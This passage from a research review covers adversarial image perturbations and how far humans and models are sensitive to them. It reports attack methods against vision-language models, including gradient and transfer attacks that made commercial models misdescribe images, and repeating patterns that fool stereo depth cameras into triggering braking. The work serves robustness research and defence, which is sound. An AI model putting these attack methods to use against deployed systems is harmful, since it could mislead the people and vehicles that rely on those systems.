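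At the smallest budget, people chose the copy that the attack had made more cat-like (or truck-like, and so on) on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Averaged over all four budgets, people did so on 55% to 57% of trials. People gave different answers for the same pair of images when the question changed, so they were not just choosing the sharper copy.

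These results show that people are somewhat sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but not that they are vulnerable in the same way. When people had to label a single perturbed image, they made few errors even at 16/255. Perturbations from both convolutional networks and transformers influenced people, so Veerabadran and colleagues think the cause is statistical patterns in natural images rather than a resemblance between a network's design and the brain. This fits evidence from Ilyas and colleagues that many perturbations contain real information about the target class, though people seem to give that information very little weight.

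An earlier dispute shows how much such results depend on experimental design. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including pictures that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the labels offered. They suggest that people had made educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Many of these pictures were not small changes to photographs, so neither result is strong evidence about norm-bounded perturbations.

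### Perturbations made with robust networks

The perturbations in the experiments above came mostly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared such perturbations with ones made by attacking adversarially trained networks. They showed ImageNet photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, without noise afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

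Perturbations with an l2 budget of 30, made using a network trained at a budget of 3, changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very short glimpse.

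A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of that length doesn't stop people recognizing objects. But a budget of 30 is ten times the one used to train the network, and about five times the longest perturbation allowed by the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The chance that people chose the target category passed 10% at a perturbation length of about 9. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a second robust network.

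It is debatable whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled their participants. If an attack adds enough of a bird to a photograph of a dog that most people report a bird, "bird" may be the right answer. That answer is a mistake if the image keeps its original label by definition, but not if human vision determines the label. The experiment is therefore better evidence that labels can change inside a large l2 ball than that human vision makes errors there.

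Whether an image's original label still fits after an attack depends on the network used to compute the perturbation as well as the size of the budget. Attacks on robust networks tend to make an image resemble another class, so as networks become more robust, attacks at a fixed budget may produce more images whose original label no longer fits.

### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for this problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They first asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. If the synthetic images matched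 real ones perfectly, it would be

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last one remains.

A second fit converts the loss L into robust accuracy, approximately 1.2575 − 0.7496L. With unlimited weights and images, L is 0.48 and robust accuracy is 89.8%. An alternative formula in the same study leaves a loss of 0.52, which gives 86.8%. If the images come from one of the best generators in the study instead of being perfect, the remaining loss is 0.56 and the limit is about 84%. These accuracies are for attacks using 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack typically gives figures about one percentage point lower.

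The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The largest network in the study reached 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect training images. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time about 3,000 years. By their formula for computation, it is about 700 million times what their largest network required. Even then, their fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 89%, a little below their estimate for people.

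An extrapolation that long can't establish a limit. The constant 0.48 comes from fitting a curve to networks whose robust accuracy was far below 90%, and a different curve could fit the same data and level off at a different value. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training recipe. The vision transformer that reached 74.97% in 2025 belongs to a different family, and a better method could change both the compute required and the limit.

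### The images that fooled the best model

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, to see whether the images themselves contributed to the limit. Three people labelled the attacked versions, then the unaltered ones, and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

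The average person labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Adding those correct answers to the 7,371 images that the network got right gives an estimate of 90.46% for people on the whole test set. The estimate assumes that people would also get all of the network's correct images right. As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the attack was aimed at the network, so the estimate doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

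The network also mislabelled 632 of the 2,629 unaltered versions. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The paper attributes the 9.5 points missing from the human estimate to the attack, but human errors of the kind made on unaltered versions could account for about 3 of them.

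The study counts an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, as with a horse that had come to look like another animal. The other invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

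Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273, and the network's score rises because all 727 had counted as failures:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 correct, 73.71% | 7,371 correct, 79.49% |
| Estimate for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The main weakness is that the three judges were members of the research team. They knew that an attack had altered the images, and three people are too few to show how much judgements vary. The team put some of the images in a public quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

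The corrected score may be too high for two reasons. First, an image counts as invalid because of the one perturbation that AutoAttack returned, but the same ball may contain another adversarial example that people would still label correctly. Second, nobody checked the balls around the 7,371 images that the network got right. Some of these balls may also contain pictures of a different class, to which the network wrongly gives the original label. If that were true for 300 of the images, and the researchers removed those too, the score would be 78.8%.

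Even so, the study undermines the idea that 100% is the right target at 8/255. If the judges were right, at least 7% of the test images can be changed, within that bound, into a picture that the original label doesn't fit. A network that kept the original label for those pictures would score higher but agree less with people.

### Networks that ignore real changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this reverse failure on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for a small change that makes people see a different digit while the classifier's answer stays the same. Such a change exploits a classifier that is not sensitive enough, rather than the excessive sensitivity that ordinary adversarial examples exploit.

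This can happen, for example, with an l-infinity budget of 0.4. Blank pixels have the value 0 and ink has the value 1, so an attacker can raise blank pixels to 0.4 and lower ink to 0.6. A classifier that first rounds every pixel at 0.5 recovers the original digit exactly, so no perturbation within the budget changes its output. A person, however, sees faded ink and new grey strokes, and may read a different number.

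Tramèr and colleagues created such images automatically by finding, for each digit, the closest training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, then moving the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

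| Change to the digit | Share of images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Automatic, l-infinity 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, l-infinity 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, l-infinity 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, l-infinity 0.4 | 88% |
| Automatic, l0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |

A published classifier with certificates for 87% of test digits at a budget of 0.4 gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images generated automatically at that budget, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificates were mathematically correct in guaranteeing that the classifier's label would not change, but in these cases it should have changed.

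Robust training made the problem worse. Among the automatically generated images at 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none, though the sample was small. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and this effect appeared even at budgets below 0.1.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because the MNIST digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and is hard for a small perturbation to change, but a digit can have that many bright pixels without being an 8. Shifting and rotating the training images discouraged such shortcuts and brought robust networks closer to people's answers, but they still did worse than an ordinary network.

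No budget avoids the conflict if the norm measures similarity differently from people. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true class. A network that is robust only within a budget below ε* may still be fooled by a larger change that leaves the class the same, while a budget above ε* requires the network to ignore a real change of class. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would allow perfect classification of each new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

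Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph changed the image by 19 in l2 norm, while random noise of the same norm was invisible. That change is well above the ImageNet budgets in common use, so this example doesn't show that those budgets are too large. The invalid CIFAR-10 images are more relevant because they arose at the budget the leaderboard uses.

### Whether human-like networks are more robust

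People classify most perturbed photographs correctly, so training a network to see more as people do might make it more robust. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Alignment*, using maps collected from people that show which parts of an image help them recognize the object. For animals, this is often the face. The neural harmonizer method adds a training loss term that penalizes differences between these maps and the network's input gradients.

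One study compared 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. More accurate networks generally needed larger l2 perturbations to change their answers (rank correlation 0.70), but those perturbations overlapped less with the image regions people rely on (correlation −0.53). Harmonized networks, which are trained to rely on the same regions as people, did well on both measures. A harmonized ResNet-50 needed a smaller average perturbation than an adversarially trained one (14.69 compared with 23.95), but it was 14% more accurate.

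These distances are probably overestimates, because the attack took only three gradient steps at each perturbation budget. The comparison may also favour the harmonizer, which reshapes the gradients that the attack follows and could therefore cause a short search to miss adversarial examples that still exist. A small test with a stronger attack gave a similar pattern. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 version of the work by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, measures minimum-norm perturbations and again reports that harmonized networks tolerate larger perturbations without losing accuracy. Neither version shows that harmonization can match adversarial training under AutoAttack.

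In a broader comparison, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (published in January 2026), Hoak, Li and McDaniel found only a weak connection between alignment and robustness. They scored 144 networks on 105 benchmarks. Some compare a network's activations with recordings from primate brains, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images. The researchers then ran AutoAttack with l-infinity budgets of up to 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, so that ordinary networks would keep some accuracy.

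| Average score on | Variation in robust accuracy explained, budget 0.25/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to people's behaviour | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on distorted or unusual images | 19.4% | 2.3% |

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did, especially those testing texture and whether a network classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, some correlations would look strong by chance. The sample also included adversarially trained networks, so a benchmark could predict robustness merely by distinguishing them from the others. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks whose first layer imitates the brain's early visual area, because their altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running. They suggest that earlier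 reports may have overstated the robustness of such networks.

Training experiments are a better test of cause than these correlations. In a conference abstract, Shao, Ren and colleagues cite recent evidence that training networks to match human brain activity improves robustness, and ask whether this happens because the networks rely on coarser visual detail. Such training could help by teaching a network to ignore the patterns that people ignore, but it would also make the network sensitive to the changes that people notice. That would be an advantage for a classifier meant to agree with people, because it should change its answer when a perturbation turns an image of a horse into an image of something else.

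## Large pretrained models and systems in use

Small perturbations still change how the largest commercial models describe images. Claude Opus 5.5 is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs to make it describe a different picture, and succeeded with 72.1% of them.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write that more pretraining has improved robustness little, if at all, unless the training included attacks. Scale does help when the training includes them. They cite *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, whose best ImageNet classifier has about a billion weights and was trained on about five billion examples. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, about 5 points higher than that of the most robust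 ImageNet model that Bunzel took from RobustBench, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 71%, about 9 points higher.

### Attacks on the vision encoder

LLaVA, an open vision-language model that researchers often attack, has three parts. A vision encoder, usually CLIP, turns the image into lists of numbers. A projection layer converts these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker with full access can compute gradients through all three. If q is the question and the correct answer consists of the words y₁ to y_T, an untargeted attack looks for

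$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x+\delta,\,q\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss from image classification, summed over the words of the answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text and minimizes the same sum for that text.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked versions of LLaVA with different encoders, using 500 images from each of six datasets. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100, and scored answers to questions about images by accuracy. In their stronger attack, they steered the model away from several correct answers instead of one, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed.

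| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Captions, 8/255, stronger attack | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 | Questions, 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images) | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Encoder pretrained on attacked images | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
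| The same, plus adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Fine-tuning lowers the score on clean captions by 12.8 points, while pretraining on attacked images lowers it by 4.2 points and gives much more robustness. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a fine-tuned encoder has to keep its outputs close to CLIP's so that an existing language model can still use them, which limits how robust it can become. The pretrained encoder has no such limit, but the language model has to be trained to work with it. A larger encoder of the same kind scored 100.0 on clean captions, almost the same as CLIP, and 44.2 under the stronger attack.

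The weakness seems to lie mostly in the encoder. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images, caption scores on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the stronger attack stayed at zero. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that computes gradients only through the encoder. It uses less memory and time than an attack on the full model and works against several models.

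CLIP can also classify images directly, by choosing the label whose text best matches the picture. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compares its ImageNet accuracy before and after adversarial fine-tuning:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| FARE | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| TeCoA, another fine-tuning method | 34.9% | 18.9% |

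FARE loses 10.9 points of clean accuracy and TeCoA loses 24.8, and both still fail on most attacked images. The paper's own method, a form of prompt tuning, scores 66.0% on clean images and 58.4% under attack. This result is worth checking with attacks designed specifically against the method, because it is so far ahead of adversarial fine-tuning and many earlier defences turned out to be masking gradients.

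Adding random noise to images takes less compute than training a robust model, but it gives more limited protection. Malik and colleagues added noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA processed it, which raised its scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked image closer to its output for the original, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still worked when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies, but it failed against an attacker who had full access and adapted to it.

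### Transfer to commercial models

Outside researchers can't compute gradients through a commercial model, so they attack open encoders and rely on transfer. Shahgir and colleagues start with a photograph x and a target picture x_t, and look for the perturbation that makes the two most similar to M open encoders E₁ to E_M:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x+\delta),\,E_i(x_t)\big).$$

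They then ask the commercial model to caption both the perturbed photograph and the target. A separate language model rates how similar the captions are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating is at least 0.5. The table gives success rates for their strongest version, which uses five encoders and a budget of 16/255:

| Photographs | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Six open models, average |
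|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, classes held out of the attack's training | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% | 74.3% |
| ObjectNet, a separate collection | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% | 59.6% |

An older attack in the same study succeeded only 0.4% of the time on ImageNet, so the judge rarely counts unrelated captions as matches, an error that could inflate these rates.

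The attack's success depends heavily on the size of the budget. On the open models, a version with three encoders succeeded 69.0% of the time at 16/255 but only 25.4% at 8/255. A budget of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. Still, in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people who labelled single images made few errors at 16/255, so most of the models' wrong descriptions are probably real mistakes.

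We can't rank the three commercial models by robustness from these results. A model may resist transferred attacks because its encoder differs from the five open ones, and an attacker with access to its gradients could still fool it easily. The attacks are also improving, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, notes that simple transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones. Its attack works better with several encoders and random variation of the image during the search.

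The computation these attacks require is also falling. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network to produce perturbations directly from the photograph and the target picture. In four passes, it fooled the open models 53.4% of the time with about 1/150 of the computation of the best gradient attack, which fooled them 61.6% of the time in 300 steps. When the gradient attack started from the network's output instead of random noise, it reached 63.4% in 50 steps.

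### Reasoning before answering

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts images. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered with perturbations of up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning improved accuracy on these images, but also on the unaltered versions. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, even with the most reasoning shown.

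McDonald and colleagues think that reasoning helps only if the encoder still passes on useful information. They gave three versions of LLaVA the same photographs with 30 possible labels each:

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
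| Delta2-LLaVA, adversarially trained throughout | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, the gain was statistically significant for the two robust versions but not for ordinary LLaVA. This is weak evidence by itself, since the gains for LLaVA and the FARE version differ by only 3 points, or six photographs. The results for larger models are clearer evidence. With 1,000 possible labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images from 27.0% to only 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, and neither gain was significant.

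The best evidence comes from changing the encoder of a single model. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained to reason, gained little on attacked images from thousands of extra words of reasoning. After McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its encoder on attacked images, the same extra reasoning helped significantly. For one attacked photograph of a weevil, the insect's snout came up 28 times in the fine-tuned version's reasoning. It came up four times in the original version's reasoning, which concluded that the snout was absent and led to a wrong answer.

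Stating the correct answer in the prompt doesn't protect a weak encoder either. In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked about an object's shape, colour or texture, included a sentence giving the correct answer, and told the model to trust that sentence over the image if the two disagreed. Even when the prompt repeated the sentence five times, an attacker with full access to the model and a budget of 16/255 made ordinary LLaVA answer wrongly after an average of 7 gradient steps. The version with FARE took about 27 steps. Attacks on Delta2-LLaVA did not succeed within 100 steps, though a longer search might have.

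Shahgir and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to low, so their results don't show how the 2026 commercial models would do with more time to reason.

### What developers report

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested a new model. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only disallowed requests that combine text and images. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists several tests of how well the models use images, but no section on perturbed images. Both companies also test whether people can get around a model's safeguards or redirect it with hidden instructions.

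The companies may have run unpublished tests with norm-bounded perturbations. They could measure robustness much more precisely than outsiders because they can compute gradients through their own models. The transfer results for a commercial model give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

### Whether real attackers stay inside the ball

An attacker has a reason to stay inside a norm ball only if a person would notice a larger change and act on it. The attacker must also be able to adjust individual pixel values. In a separate 2018 paper, Justin Gilmer and co-authors argued that real attackers rarely need to work this way, and Giovanni Apruzzese and co-authors made a similar case in 2022. For example, someone uploading a picture to an automated filter may not care if it looks strange. Someone trying to mislead a car usually can't edit the camera's pixels,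 but can put a large object in front of it. Talluri adds that real attackers combine several kinds of change, such as moving the image, compressing it and altering its content.

A September 2026 attack on stereo cameras shows how well a visible change can work. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The distance to that point is the focal length times the gap between the lenses, divided by how far the point shifts between the pictures. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres, a point 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object carries a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match as well as the true shift of 12, and they give distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

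Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo cameras report, without computing adversarial perturbations. They made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer to a ZED2, a popular commercial model. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. The attack also worked on three deep-learning models that estimate depth, and existing defences did not stop it.

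Not every repeating pattern works. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated patch changed the estimated distance only from 7 to 7.1 metres, so the attack needed an optimized pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness they exploited to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how people calibrate them, so success may depend on matching the pattern to the camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes an intermediate approach, which searches through patterns that differ in visible features such as shape, brightness and texture, instead of adjusting individual pixels.

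A certificate for an l-infinity budget of 8/255 would not cover any of these patterns, because they change many pixels by much more than that. Carlini and colleagues defend the norm ball as a minimal test, which a model must pass to be robust in any wider sense. Their argument holds if the attacker can make every change in the ball B, so that the full set of possible changes A contains B. In that case,

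$$\text{robust accuracy over } A\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy over } B.$$

The argument is strongest for attackers who submit image files, because they can set every pixel exactly. It is weaker for physical attacks. Someone who paints a pattern on an obstacle can't adjust every pixel the camera records by a chosen amount, so they can't produce every perturbation within the norm bound. They might therefore fail even against a model with zero robust accuracy.

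Some people have a reason to keep their changes small. Shahgir and colleagues suggest using perturbations to protect photographs from face recognition, to stop companies from training on them without permission, and to make CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) harder for machines. The picture still has to look right to people, so the norm ball is a reasonable model of the changes these users can make.

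### What field observation can show

Records of real attacks could show which methods attackers choose and what harm results. Among the works reviewed, Talluri found none that recorded attacks on deployed systems as they happened, and says no academic lab monitors deployed systems at the scale this would need. The driving test by Bhupathiraju and colleagues shows that their attack can work on a real system, but not how often anyone tries it.

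Even good records could not replace an attack evaluation. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero. If nobody attacked it, its logs would contain only errors on about 5% of images, however long it ran.

A lack of reported attacks is also hard to interpret. Attackers may prefer easier methods, as Gilmer et al. and Apruzzese et al. would expect, or successful perturbations may go unnoticed because the result looks like an ordinary mistake. Malik et al. found that adding noise changed an ordinary CLIP encoder's output much more for attacked images than for clean ones, so an investigator could look for attacks by adding noise to misclassified images and checking for unusually large changes in the output. This might catch attackers who didn't expect the check, but one who knew about it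 could search for a perturbation that also stays stable under noise.
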